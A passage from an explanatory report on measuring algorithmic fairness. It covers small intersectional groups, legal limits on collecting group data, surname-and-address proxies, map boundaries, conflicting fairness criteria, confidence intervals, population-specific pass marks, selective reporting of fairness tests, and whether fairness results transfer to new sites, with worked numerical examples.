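Without the weighting, the groups quickly become too small to compare. Two sexes, six racial categories, four age bands and disability status make 96 combinations, or about 10 people in each from a test set of 1,000. Two sexes and the *FairI Tales* lists of castes, religions and regions make 17,280. Many of those would be empty, and even a test set of 100,000 people would average fewer than six per combination. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard metrics often flag gaps that are only noise when the combined groups are small. He proposes calculating the smallest gap detectable in a group of a given size, so that an auditor can report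 when there are too few people to tell.

### Limits on collecting group data

Evaluators often have no group labels, and the law may restrict collecting them. EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* includes ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. European evaluators can therefore usually compare men with women more easily than they can compare ethnic groups.

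The EU's AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The exception used to be in Article 10(5) and covered only providers of high-risk systems, such as tools that score creditworthiness. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which extends the exception to organisations that deploy high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Article 4a creates no duty for these added groups to test for bias.

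The processing must be "strictly necessary", and the organisation must record why other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not have worked. It must pseudonymise the data, limit their reuse, control who has access and keep them from other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

These safeguards protect people from misuse of the data, but they make a result harder to check elsewhere. The ban on access by other parties seems to rule out sharing the records with an evaluator at another organisation. Once the records are deleted, the published counts may be all that remains, and nobody can repeat the comparison with different categories.

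The permission applies before the duties so that providers can prepare. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules for the Act's listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

In 2007, France's Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity and discrimination may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. French researchers often substitute the country where a person or their parents were born. This substitute misses people whose families have lived in France for generations but who face discrimination because of their appearance or name.

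An evaluator can look for disparities between groups without knowing which group each person belongs to, as the Dutch audit did. The auditors used a bias detection tool that needs no group data to sort students into clusters, then used aggregate figures from the national statistics office to estimate the share of each cluster with a non-European migration background. The shares differed starkly, and some of the profiling characteristics were proxies for background. University students and those who lived far from their parents, for example, were less likely to have a non-European background. The method can show that a system's burden falls on clusters with many students from non-European backgrounds, but not whether those students fared worse than others in the same cluster.

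### Guessing group membership from name and address

In the United States, evaluators who lack racial data often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the probability of each racial category given a person's surname, multiplies it by the share of that category's population who live in the person's area, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, a surname might suggest a 40% chance of group B and a 60% chance of group A. If 2% of group B and 0.5% of group A live in the area, the products are 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 for group B and 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.003 for group A. The probability of group B therefore rises to 0.008 / 0.011, or about 73%.

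The calculation assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* calls this a useful simplification that is probably false. The method would also need rebuilding for India. Surnames there often indicate caste or religion, but Sambasivan and colleagues note that many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses, so an address is less informative than in a segregated American city.

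Wrong guesses about people's group membership can shrink or widen the measured gap between groups. For example, a system might select 50% of group A and 30% of group B, with 1,000 people in each. If the guess is wrong for a random 20% of each group, 200 members of A are labelled B and 200 members of B are labelled A. The measured selection rates are then 46% for A and 34% for B, so the gap falls from 20 points to 12 and the impact ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.74.

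Some systems, including the one in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, keep the probabilities instead of assigning each person to a single group. This preserves the uncertainty, but using the probabilities as weights in an average makes the estimate worse in this example, where the rates become 43.6% and 36.4%, a gap of only 7.2 points. An evaluator who knew the error rates could recover the true figures by solving two equations. Finding the error rates requires a sample with reliable labels, preferably from the place under test.

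Errors are rarely so random. Suppose instead that the system selects 50% of group A. Half of group B lives in segregated districts, where the system selects 20% of them, and half lives in mixed districts, where it selects 50%. The true rate for group B is therefore 35%, 15 points below group A's. If the guess assigns only the members of B in segregated districts to group B and everyone else to group A, the estimated rates are 20% for B and 50% for A, and the estimated gap is 30 points, double the true gap.

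Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, measured a related loss in simulated cities, where they knew which decision systems were unfair. Their audit detected 43.8% of the unfair systems using the true share of the protected group at each location and the applicants' true merit, and 22.4% using estimates of both. The estimated shares were too close to the average, which reduced the measured disparity by about a fifth.

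### Redrawing the boundaries of an area

For insurance, policing or farm subsidies, the groups may be the residents of different areas, and the result can depend on where the evaluator draws the boundaries. *Fairness by “Where”* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that makes only correct predictions in the left half of a map and only wrong ones in the right half. Dividing the map into left and right gives an accuracy of 100% in one area and 0% in the other, but dividing it into top and bottom gives 50% in both, which makes the model look perfectly fair.

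Real disparities are usually smaller and more local. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 52 people, in which 54% receive a negative decision overall but 90% do in one pocket of the map. Dividing the map in two hides this disparity, because the half that contains the pocket has a rate of 57%. Dividing it into four strips reveals the disparity only if the strips run in one direction and not the other.

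Finer divisions can also make a model look worse. If it overestimates risk by 5 points in one district and underestimates it by 5 in an equally large neighbouring one, the errors cancel when the evaluator merges the districts. *Fair Spatial Indexing* (2023) examines this effect for calibration, the match between predicted and actual frequencies. Splitting areas never lowers the average calibration error across neighbourhoods and can raise it. Scores from a city with 10 districts and one with 200 are therefore not comparable.

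One remedy is to calculate the score for many maps. Xie and colleagues used 24 grids, up to five rows by five columns, to assess a model that identified crops in California. Reporting the average and spread of the scores makes it harder to pick a flattering map, although someone still has to choose which grids to include.

A home address may also be the wrong basis for a group. Lettich and colleagues group people by the combination of places they regularly visit, such as a place of worship and a discount supermarket. In their illustration, a lender approves 40% of the people with one such routine and 60% of everyone else. An audit that grouped people by home address could miss this gap.

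Jafta and colleagues add that some differences between areas may be legitimate, such as higher flood insurance premiums near a river. They want the regulator to declare, before anyone sees the outcomes, how local such differences may be. Their audit detected 46.6% of unfair cities with one fairly coarse setting, but only 14.6% with a finer one that treated more local variation as legitimate. Outcome data cannot show which setting is right, because legitimate and unfair clustering can look identical.

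### What a report needs to state about its groups

Evaluators help readers elsewhere most by publishing counts for the finest categories they tested, because readers can merge categories but cannot split them. Suppose a system selects 30 of 100 people from the Scheduled Castes and 10 of 50 from the Scheduled Tribes. A reader who needs one combined group can calculate 40 of 150, or 27%. With only the two rates, 30% and 20%, the reader would not know how to weight them. For error rates, the counts must also be separated by true outcome.

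Very small counts can identify people, and some rules let auditors omit small categories, as New York's do. The report should then name the categories it merged or left out and give the number of people in them. It should also give:

| Item | Use at another site |
|---|---|
| The wording of each category and the law or statistical standard behind it | Shows whether a local category covers the same people |
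| Who assigned the label, when, and how many people have none | Shows which kinds of error to expect |
| The combinations tested, and whether the evaluator chose them before seeing the results | Separates planned comparisons from lucky finds |
| For guessed labels, the reference data, the method and its error rates on people with known labels | Allows a correction, or shows that none is possible |
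| For areas, the boundary files, their date and the results on other maps | Allows someone to recalculate the score on local boundaries |

When two countries' categories overlap only partly, as migration background and race do, the evaluator at the new site cannot convert the old counts into the new categories, however well those counts are documented. The evaluator has to collect new labels and measure again.

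## Choosing a fairness metric, a pass mark and a margin of error

After settling the data, the label and the groups, an evaluator has to choose a metric, decide which values pass, and estimate how much chance could have affected the result. The choice of metric matters partly because even a very good system can almost never satisfy all the usual criteria at once when base rates differ between groups.

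### Why the criteria conflict

In city one, the hiring tool had equal error rates for both groups but violated predictive parity. Algebra shows that no ordinary improvement to the tool would fix this.

Take a group of n people with base rate p. Write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of selected people who are qualified. The tool selects n × p × TPR qualified people and n × (1 − p) × FPR unqualified people. By the definition of PPV, the second number divided by the first equals (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives:

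FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova (2017) used this formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to explain the COMPAS dispute. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, their false positive rates must be proportional to p/(1 − p), the odds of having the outcome. These false positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the tool never selects an unqualified person.

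Suppose the employer in city one requires predictive parity, with a PPV of 0.89 and a TPR of 0.8 in both groups. The false positive rate for group B then has to fall from 10% to 2.5%, so an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. In city two, where the base rates are closer, group B's rate only has to fall to 6.7%, and an unqualified applicant from group A is 1.5 times as likely to get an interview. Predictive parity conflicts with equal false positive rates in both cities, but the size of the gap depends on the groups' base rates.

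For COMPAS, Chouldechova found reoffending rates of 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. With equal PPV and TPR, the formula gives a false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The actual ratio was nearly 2 because the TPR was also higher for Black defendants. The processing error in ProPublica's file inflates the reoffending rates, so the exact multiple is uncertain. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off for "high risk", 4 on a ten-point scale, was too low and preferred 7, but the gaps in error rates persisted at 7.

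Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before they are turned into yes-or-no decisions. They considered three conditions. Calibration within groups means, for example, that 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 have the outcome. The two balance conditions require the average score to be the same in both groups, one among people who have the outcome and the other among people who do not.

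We can call these two averages y and x. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, or p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. If this has to hold for two different values of p, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions and still be useless, for example by giving everyone the base rate as their score.

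Equalising the base rates in a dataset can still leave a disparity that the usual metrics miss. Narla cites work by Sariola and colleagues (2026), who resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The usual metrics then suggested parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from an audit study.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) showed that slightly relaxing the fairness criteria leaves a large set of models that satisfy several of them together. This is compatible with the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that approximate fairness on all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, because a tolerance of a few percentage points can be enough. In city two, the hiring tool has equal error rates and a gap in PPV of 4.7 points, so it meets both criteria at a tolerance of 5 points.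 In city one the gap is 22 points, so an evaluator who found no conflict in city two would be wrong to promise the same there.

A system can also change the base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and predictive parity can both hold when people change their behaviour in response to a classifier, for example by training for a job they now have a chance of getting. Chouldechova's formula still applies, so the change in behaviour must work by bringing the groups' base rates together. How people respond will differ from place to place.

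### Matching the metric to the decision

Because the criteria conflict, the choice of metric has to depend on how the decision affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, because the main harm is a missed case. It suggests equal false positive rates for detention, because each false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. It suggests calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold.

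Chouldechova shows how to calculate the harm from one of these gaps. Suppose everyone rated high risk gets a 24-month sentence and everyone else gets 12 months. If the tool wrongly rates 40% of non-reoffenders in one group as high risk and 20% in another, the first group's non-reoffenders serve 2.4 months longer on average (12 × 0.2). If a high rating brings support instead of punishment, the same gap means the first group's non-reoffenders get more help. A metric chosen for sentencing may therefore be wrong for a probation service that uses the same scores.

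A standard cannot prove a system fair by making its list of metrics longer. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that passing a finite checklist of criteria never certifies fairness, even when base rates are equal. In the basic case, each criterion compares the average of some quantity between two groups. If the groups' data differ in any way, there is always another quantity, not on the checklist, whose averages differ. Adding well-chosen criteria does shrink the largest difference that could remain. However, the theorem counts every statistical difference between groups as a possible unfairness, including differences to which nobody would object.

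### Metrics that mislead or repeat each other

Long lists also contain many weak metrics. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, found 63 fairness metrics in 42 studies relevant to medicine. Only 19 came from work on health care. Many overlapped, and slight differences in their formulas led to inconsistent interpretations.

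Of the 63 metrics, 48 compare a model's outputs with recorded outcomes, so any fault in the label carries over to the metric, as with the algorithm that predicted health costs. The results of 33 of the metrics depend on a decision threshold, which researchers often choose arbitrarily, and parity at one threshold does not guarantee parity at another.

Matos and colleagues rate equalised odds as "inadvisable" despite its popularity. They object to merging two error rates into one number when there is no agreed way to do it. Suppose the gap in true positive rates is 0.02 and the gap in false positive rates is 0.12. If the maximum allowed gap is 0.1, a system fails when evaluators report the larger gap, 0.12, but passes when they report the average, 0.07. Matos and colleagues are more willing to accept reporting the two gaps separately when both rates matter and there is a rationale for the threshold.

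They recommend three metrics, each with conditions. The first compares AUROC between groups, alongside a check of calibration. The second compares selection rates among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as their other illnesses. The third, subgroup net benefit, is the only one of the 63 that they classify as measuring clinical usefulness:

Net benefit = TPR × p − FPR × (1 − p) × w

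Here w is the odds at the decision threshold, which weights the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive. At a threshold of 20%, w is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A test with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 then has a net benefit of 0.39 in a group where half the patients have the disease and 0.14 in a group where a fifth have it. The difference comes from how common the disease is in each group, so a hospital should not treat it as unfairness. For the same reason, it should not compare its raw figures with those of a hospital that has different patients.

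These ratings are the reviewers' judgement, and the reviewers call for simulations and real-world studies to test them. They also doubt that equality should always be the aim. A model with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 for two groups has the same gap as one with 0.70 and 0.60, but the second may perform too poorly to use for anyone. They would require a minimum performance for every group, which also avoids rewarding a developer who closes a gap by making the model worse for the better-served group.

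Rampisela and colleagues count more than 30 fairness metrics for recommender systems. Many cannot reach the ends of their scale, some fail because they divide by zero, and some are redundant because they lead to the same conclusions as others.

Some of these metrics are based on the Gini index, and the range of scores it can reach can depend on the service. The index runs from 0, when every item gets the same exposure, to nearly 1, when one of many items gets all of it. Suppose a service has 1,000 items and shows 10 of them to each of its 10 users. It has only 100 places to fill, so at least 900 items get no exposure, and the lowest possible Gini index is 0.9. With 100 users, it would have 1,000 places, enough to show every item once, so the lowest possible index would be 0. A score of 0.9 is therefore the best possible result with 10 users but a very poor one with 100.

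Rampisela and colleagues propose rescaling each score so that 0 is the fairest result possible in the setting and 1 is the least fair. In their example, a metric runs only from 0.3 to 0.6, so a score of 0.5 becomes 0.67. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that, in experiments, the corrected measures resolved the limitations in all but isolated cases. However, rescaling does not make the metrics agree. *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* (2023) found disagreements even among measures of the same kind of fairness.

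### The margin of error

Matos and colleagues found that studies rarely report confidence intervals for fairness metrics. This matters because the smallest group usually determines how precise the result is.

Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 people in one group and 17 of 40 in another. The selection rates are 50% and 42.5%, so the impact ratio R is 0.85, which passes at 0.8. A standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval works with the logarithm of the ratio. If the tool selects x₁ of n₁ people in the first group and x₂ of n₂ in the second, the standard error of ln R is:

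SE = √(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂)

Here SE is √(1/100 − 1/200 + 1/17 − 1/40), or 0.197. The interval runs from R × e^(−1.96 × SE) to R × e^(1.96 × SE), or 0.58 to 1.25. The data are compatible with either a serious disadvantage or an advantage for the smaller group. If the tool had selected two fewer people from that group, the ratio would have been 0.75 and the tool would have failed.

A pass mark is therefore incomplete without a rule for uncertainty. This tool passes if the rule uses only the ratio. It also passes if the auditor must show that the ratio is below 0.8, because the upper limit is well above that. It fails if the developer must show that the ratio is at least 0.8. The developer would need about 2,500 people in each group to show this with the same selection rates.

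The formula is unreliable for very small counts and fails if the tool selects nobody from a group. It accounts only for chance in who was sampled, not for errors in the labels or in the assignment of people to groups.

Fairness metrics tend to be noisier than accuracy because they subtract or divide two estimates, each from only part of the data. A test set large enough to measure accuracy may therefore be far too small to measure fairness. Kamp, Li Zhao and Kutty, in *Robustness of Fairness*, drew 800 new test sets at random from the same held-out records and scored each model on all of them. For a standard model on the COMPAS data, the variance of the gap in true positive rates was nearly ten times the variance of accuracy, with standard deviations of about 4.5 and 1.5 percentage points. On German credit data, the variance of the gap was about eight times that of accuracy.

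Noise makes results less precise, and it also makes a fair system look unfair, because a gap between groups can't be smaller than zero and the lowest impact ratio can't be above 1. Suppose a tool selects each person with a probability of 50%, regardless of group, and there are ten groups of 40 people. The lowest and highest selection rates will typically be around 38% and 62%. That gives an impact ratio of about 0.6, so the tool would usually fail even though it has no disparity.

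### A pass mark set for each population

Jafta and colleagues built an audit to address this problem in decisions, such as those on loans or insurance, about people in different places. Their metric compares pairs of people with similar merit. A pair counts against the system if the person in the area with the larger protected group gets the unfavourable decision and the other person does not. It counts more if their merits are closer or their areas differ more. The score ranges from 0 to 1.

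A fair system's expected score is above zero because the metric counts chance differences in only one direction. If two people each have a 50% chance of refusal, there is a 25% chance that the system refuses only the one in the area with the larger protected group. The reverse is equally likely, but the metric does not count it. The expected score of a fair system depends on who lives where, which people are comparable, and how likely each person is to be refused. It averaged about 0.042 in the simplest simulated cities.

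The audit has six steps:

1. The regulator, with experts and affected people, declares which features make two people comparable. The auditor later removes the part of each feature that location explains.
2. The regulator declares what a fair system could look like, including how much its decisions may cluster in particular areas for legitimate reasons.
3. The auditor estimates the protected group's share of each area and the effect of location on the features, without using the decisions under audit.
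4. The auditor calculates a range of plausible values for the disparity and takes a low value from that range as the score. This avoids flagging a disparity that is large but very uncertain.
5. The auditor simulates decisions by the declared fair system for the same people, recalculates the score each time, and flags the real system if its score is among the highest 5%.
6. The auditor reports the verdict with the declarations, the scores a fair system would get in this population, and the limits of the conclusion.

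Jafta and colleagues tested the audit on simulated cities of 800 people, with the protected group concentrated in some areas. In the harder simulations, outcomes also clustered geographically for legitimate reasons unrelated to the group. The researchers made the decisions fair in some cities and unfair in others, and generally simulated at least 500 cities for each setting.

Step 2 made a large difference. An audit that assumed fair decisions depend only on merit, ignoring legitimate clustering, flagged 15.9% of the fair cities. With the correct description of a fair system, it flagged 5.3%, close to the intended 5%. For both figures, the audit was given each area's true group share and each person's true merit.

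To test step 5, the researchers took a pass mark that 5% of fair cities without clustering would exceed and applied it to cities with clustering. They compared this pass mark with one calculated for each city.

| Cities flagged as unfair | Audit given the true inputs | Audit that estimates them |
|---|---|---|
| Fair cities, borrowed pass mark | 21.0% | 9.2% |
| Fair cities, own pass mark | 6.2% | 3.4% |
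| Unfair cities, borrowed pass mark | 68.4% | 27.4% |
| Unfair cities, own pass mark | 43.8% | 22.4% |

Clustering barely changed the average score of fair cities, but it made their scores vary much more, because the legitimate clusters happened to overlap with the protected group's neighbourhoods in some cities and not in others. Larger samples helped only a little. With the true inputs, the borrowed pass mark flagged 25.0% of fair cities with 400 people and 17.8% of those with 1,600, because more data on each city does not remove the differences between cities.

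Two of the cities show that a borrowed pass mark can fail a fair city or pass an unfair one. The borrowed mark was 0.0441, and scores above the mark fail. City A was fair and scored 0.0468, so it would have failed under the borrowed mark but passed under its own mark of 0.0508. City B was unfair and scored 0.0405, so it would have passed under the borrowed mark but failed under its own mark of 0.0396. Jafta and colleagues picked these cities to illustrate the problem, so the two cases do not show how often such reversals happen.

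The audit's main weakness is its low detection rate. When the inputs had to be estimated, as a real auditor would have to do, the audit missed more than three-quarters of the unfair cities. The unfairness injected into those cities was large enough that a person with a 50% chance of refusal in an area where the protected group made up 20% of residents would have had a 62% chance in an area where it made up 60%. If half of all systems were unfair to this degree, the rates in the table imply that 87% of the systems the audit flags would be unfair, but so would 45% of those it passes. A flag is therefore strong evidence of unfairness, but a regulator can learn almost nothing from a pass. Jafta and colleagues likewise say that a failure to flag is weak evidence of fairness.

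Calibrating the pass mark to each city reduced false alarms but also reduced detections. The detection rate fell by about a fifth (from 27.4% to 22.4%) for the audit that estimates its inputs, and by more than a third for the one given the true inputs. The borrowed pass mark's higher detection rate is not a good reason to borrow, because it came with a false alarm rate that nobody had chosen.

Jafta and colleagues simulated the realistic version of the audit with only one city size and one strength of unfairness, in a scenario they designed to be difficult. With the true inputs, their preferred description of a fair system flagged 10.2% of fair cities of 1,600 people as unfair, twice the intended rate, so recalibrating for each city does not guarantee the right error rate. The metric also ignores discrimination between people in the same neighbourhood. The exact percentages are unlikely to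 hold elsewhere, but a borrowed pass mark could fail for the same reason wherever a fair system's score depends on the population.

### Choosing the test that passes

Every choice so far lets a developer pick the option that looks best. Black, Gillis and Hall's *D-Hacking* (2024) uses the term "discrimination hacking", or d-hacking, for selecting models by their fairness on a particular sample. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers repeat analyses until one appears statistically significant. D-hacking can happen without intent to deceive.

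Researchers trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women, using ten random splits into training and test sets. Logistic regression was the worst on average, with a gap of 20.1 percentage points compared with 9.0 to 10.6 for the others. On one split, however, its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four, so a developer who reported only that split could present the least fair type of model as the fairest. On German credit data, logistic regression was again the worst on average, with a gap of 9.2 points, but its gap on its best split was only 0.8 points.

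An unfair system often needs only a few attempts to pass a fairness test. If it has a 20% chance of passing on any one random sample, a developer who tries ten independent samples has an 89% chance of at least one pass.

Choosing the metric after seeing the results is a form of fairness hacking, and it can produce the desired result without relying on chance. In city one, the hiring tool's developer could correctly report a gap of zero in both error rates, while a critic could just as correctly report an impact ratio of 0.53. The multiverse analysis of health insurance predictions showed how much scope there is for this kind of selective reporting.

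Searching through many models is a sensible way to find a less discriminatory one, but it is a mistake to report the chosen model's score on the same data used to choose it. A developer can avoid this by choosing the model on one set of records and testing it once on another. Reporting the average and spread over many splits of the data also helps, and would have revealed the problem with the logistic regression model.

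Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their planned fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. Jafta and colleagues want developers to time-stamp the plan, as in a clinical trial, and to also report the verdict under slightly stricter and looser versions of the declared choices. For a hiring audit, such a plan would name the groups, the metric, the pass mark, the rule for handling uncertainty and the minimum group size before anyone calculates a selection rate.

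Declaring a poor metric in advance does not make it valid, and the plan's author can still benefit if the metric suits the system's known strengths. Following the plan strictly can also do harm when the data contain a surprise, such as the eight defendants in Narla's COMPAS test who reversed the apparent effect of a fairness method. An evaluator should then be free to add an analysis, as long as the report labels it as unplanned and still gives the planned result.

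A developer who already holds the test data can privately run every option, choose the best, and then register it as the plan. This is the hardest problem to prevent. A timestamp proves only that the plan came before the official test. The official test needs records that the developer has not seen, which an independent evaluator could withhold or collect after the developer files the plan.

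## Checking whether a fairness result holds at a new site

A fairness test describes only the site its records came from, even if the developer has never seen those records. An employer in another city or a hospital in another country needs to know whether the gap between groups will be the same there. They can sometimes work this out from how the two sites differ, but usually they have to measure again.

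### Conditions under which a gap stays the same

A fixed system treats the same inputs the same way at every site, so a group's selection rate can change only if the mix of inputs within that group changes. Schrouff and colleagues state their conditions for transfer using V for the system's inputs, A for the group, Y for the true outcome and S for the site. ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "among people with the same".

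- The demographic parity gap stays the same if V ⊥ S | A, which means that the inputs follow the same distribution at both sites within each group.
- The equalised odds gap stays the same if V ⊥ S | A, Y, which requires this within each combination of group and true outcome instead.

Under a third condition, Y ⊥ S | V, people with the same inputs are equally likely to have the outcome at both sites, so the system's error rate for those people stays the same. The system's overall accuracy for a group can still change if a larger share of that group's cases are hard to predict at the new site.

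In the hiring example, only the base rates differed between the two cities, so only the equalised odds condition held. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves more generally that when only the base rates within groups differ, the equalised odds gap stays fixed while the demographic parity gap changes. Apart from degenerate cases, no useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity under two different sets of base rates. An employer who adjusted the tool to give equal selection rates in city one would have to adjust it again in city two.

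These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A gap can also stay the same by chance, for example if both groups' selection rates fall by the same amount. It is also enough for the system's scores to meet the condition, and checking the scores is much easier than checking every pixel of an image.

### Types of shift

Schrouff and colleagues classify shifts by which part of the data the site affects directly.

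| Type of shift | What differs between sites | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | The mix of groups | Older patients |
| Covariate | The inputs, among people with the same underlying causes | A different camera |
| Label | The outcome, among people with the same underlying causes | A disease is more common, or doctors diagnose it differently |
| Compound | More than one of these | A new device that changes both the images and who gets examined |

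A purely demographic shift does not change either gap, because each rate is calculated within a group. But this holds only for the characteristics the evaluator uses to group patients. If the women at the new hospital are older than those at the original one, the gap between men and women can change even though nothing has changed among women of the same age.

The effect of a label shift depends on whether the label causes the inputs or the inputs cause the label. In diagnosis from images, the disease causes how the image looks. If the disease becomes more common but looks the same, error rates stay fixed and selection rates change. In risk prediction, the inputs often cause the outcome, as smoking causes heart disease. If the same risk factors lead to more disease at the new site, selection rates stay fixed, because the inputs have not changed, but error rates can change. Covariate and compound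 shifts can change the gaps between groups in both error rates and selection rates.

### Testing which shifts are present

Schrouff and colleagues also developed a test for these shifts. It needs a small set of labelled cases from the new site. The evaluator starts by drawing a diagram of which variables cause which. For skin conditions, the researchers assumed that age and sex affect both the condition and the image, and that the condition affects the image.

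The test then checks whether each variable differs between sites among people with the same values for that variable's causes. To do this, it weights the cases so that the causes have the same distribution at both sites. Without weighting, a site with older patients would have more age-related conditions even if each age group were equally healthy at both sites. The test calculates the weights with a classifier trained to predict which site a case came from. It then compares the weighted averages and repeats the comparison on many random resamples. An image has too many dimensions to compare directly, so the test compares the outputs of a model that predicts the condition from the image.

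The researchers checked the test on data where they knew whether there was a shift. When they compared random parts of the US data with each other, the test wrongly detected a shift in 2% to 8.5% of comparisons, close to the intended rate of 5%. When they removed young acne patients from one part, the test correctly detected a shift in age and in the frequency of acne, and none in the images.

A significant result shows that something has shifted, but a non-significant one is weak evidence of stability, since the test may have had too few cases to detect a shift. The causal diagram is an assumption, and the test cannot detect changes in anything that one of the sites did not record.

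### Two medical systems that did not transfer

Schrouff and colleagues trained a skin condition model on 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two US states. Its largest accuracy gap between age groups rose from 1.05 percentage points on US cases to 12.86 on a Colombian test set of 1,843 cases. A prediction counted as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three.

Every part of the data had shifted. The median age was 40 in the US data and 44 in the Colombian data. After adjustment for age and sex, 3 of the 27 condition categories differed significantly in frequency. The images also differed, even among people of the same age and sex with the same condition. Among women over 65 with one common type of benign growth, the median case had three photographs in the US and five in Colombia. None of the conditions for transfer held, so the failure is unsurprising, but the test does not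 show how much each shift contributed to the 12.86 points.

Their other example took place within a single Boston hospital. They trained a model on 17,641 patients from its general intensive care units to predict stays of more than three days, and tested it on 10,442 patients from its cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings. But the model underserved patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and favoured them in the cardiac units, so a report giving only the size of the gap would wrongly suggest that the result had transferred.

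The researchers then corrected the model's predictions to equalise error rates between age groups in the general units. This made the error rates there almost equal and cut the accuracy gap to 0.8 points. In the cardiac units, however, the equalised odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap reached 11.4 points. A fairness correction can therefore make a model less fair at a site whose data was not used to develop the correction.

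### Chest X-rays from six sources

Two cases cannot show how often fairness fails to transfer. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on this question. The team trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on five other collections, three from the United States, one from Spain and one from Vietnam. They trained one model for each combination of four tasks (finding three conditions, or recognising a healthy image), four ways of grouping people (age, sex, race, and sex with race), six training methods, 12 settings of each method and three random starts.

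For each of the 16 pairings of task and grouping, they calculated how closely the models' results in Boston correlated with their results elsewhere. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston consistently had a higher one elsewhere. Fairness, measured as the gap in the error rate that leads to missed illness, was much less predictable:

| Correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere | Pairings |
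|---|---|
| Negative | 5 |
| Positive but weak (below 0.5) | 3 |
| Positive, 0.5 or above | 8 |

The correlation between models' fairness gaps in Boston and their gaps elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age. For collapsed lungs with patients grouped by sex and race, it was −0.50, so the models with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. A hospital that picks the fairest model from the developer's results would do well in about half of these pairings of condition and patient grouping, but it couldn't tell from those results which half.

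These correlations concern the ranking of models, so even 0.98 does not mean the gaps were the same size. The researchers also merged the five outside collections, which may hide differences between them. Only one of the five recorded race, so the researchers tested transfer to only one hospital system for the eight pairings that involve race.

The earlier preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), reports the same correlations and the same total of 3,456 models. Its methods section gives 15 settings for each training method, while the journal version gives 12, which appears to be right because 15 would make 4,320 models. The journal version adds tests for shift between sites, which found significant differences in the images and in how common the conditions were. It also reports that some gaps shrank when the researchers rebalanced the test set so that each condition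 was equally common in every group. Significant gaps remained, so base rates were not the only cause.

### Finding which group's results changed

Yang and colleagues suggest a simple way to examine a gap that has changed. For two groups, such as women and men:

gap at the target = gap at the source + change in women's error rate − change in men's error rate

They applied this to a model that Yang and colleagues had trained on X-rays from Stanford to recognise healthy images. A false positive here means telling a sick patient that nothing is wrong. At Stanford, the false positive rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 points, which was not significant. In Boston, the rate was 3.2 points higher for women. Women's rate had risen by 3.9 points and men's by 0.8. (With the published source gap of −0.1, the parts add up to 3.0 rather than 3.2. Rounding or a reversed sign could explain the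 difference.)

The formula is true of any two sets of numbers, so it can't explain why a gap changed, but it shows where to look for the cause. The model had become worse for everyone and much worse for women, so the hospital should investigate what differs about the women's X-rays or diagnoses. The formula also shows when a gap has shrunk only because the better-served group's results got worse.

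The score threshold is a likely cause of such changes. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), one model still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs well at a new hospital, with an AUROC above 0.82. But at the threshold chosen on the original data, the share of those patients it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. If two groups had equal numbers of these patients, their detection rates could differ by at most 1.6 points. The model would look fair, like the Puerto Rico income model, because it missed nearly all the patients with fluid in the lungs in both groups.

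### Limits on how far a gap can move

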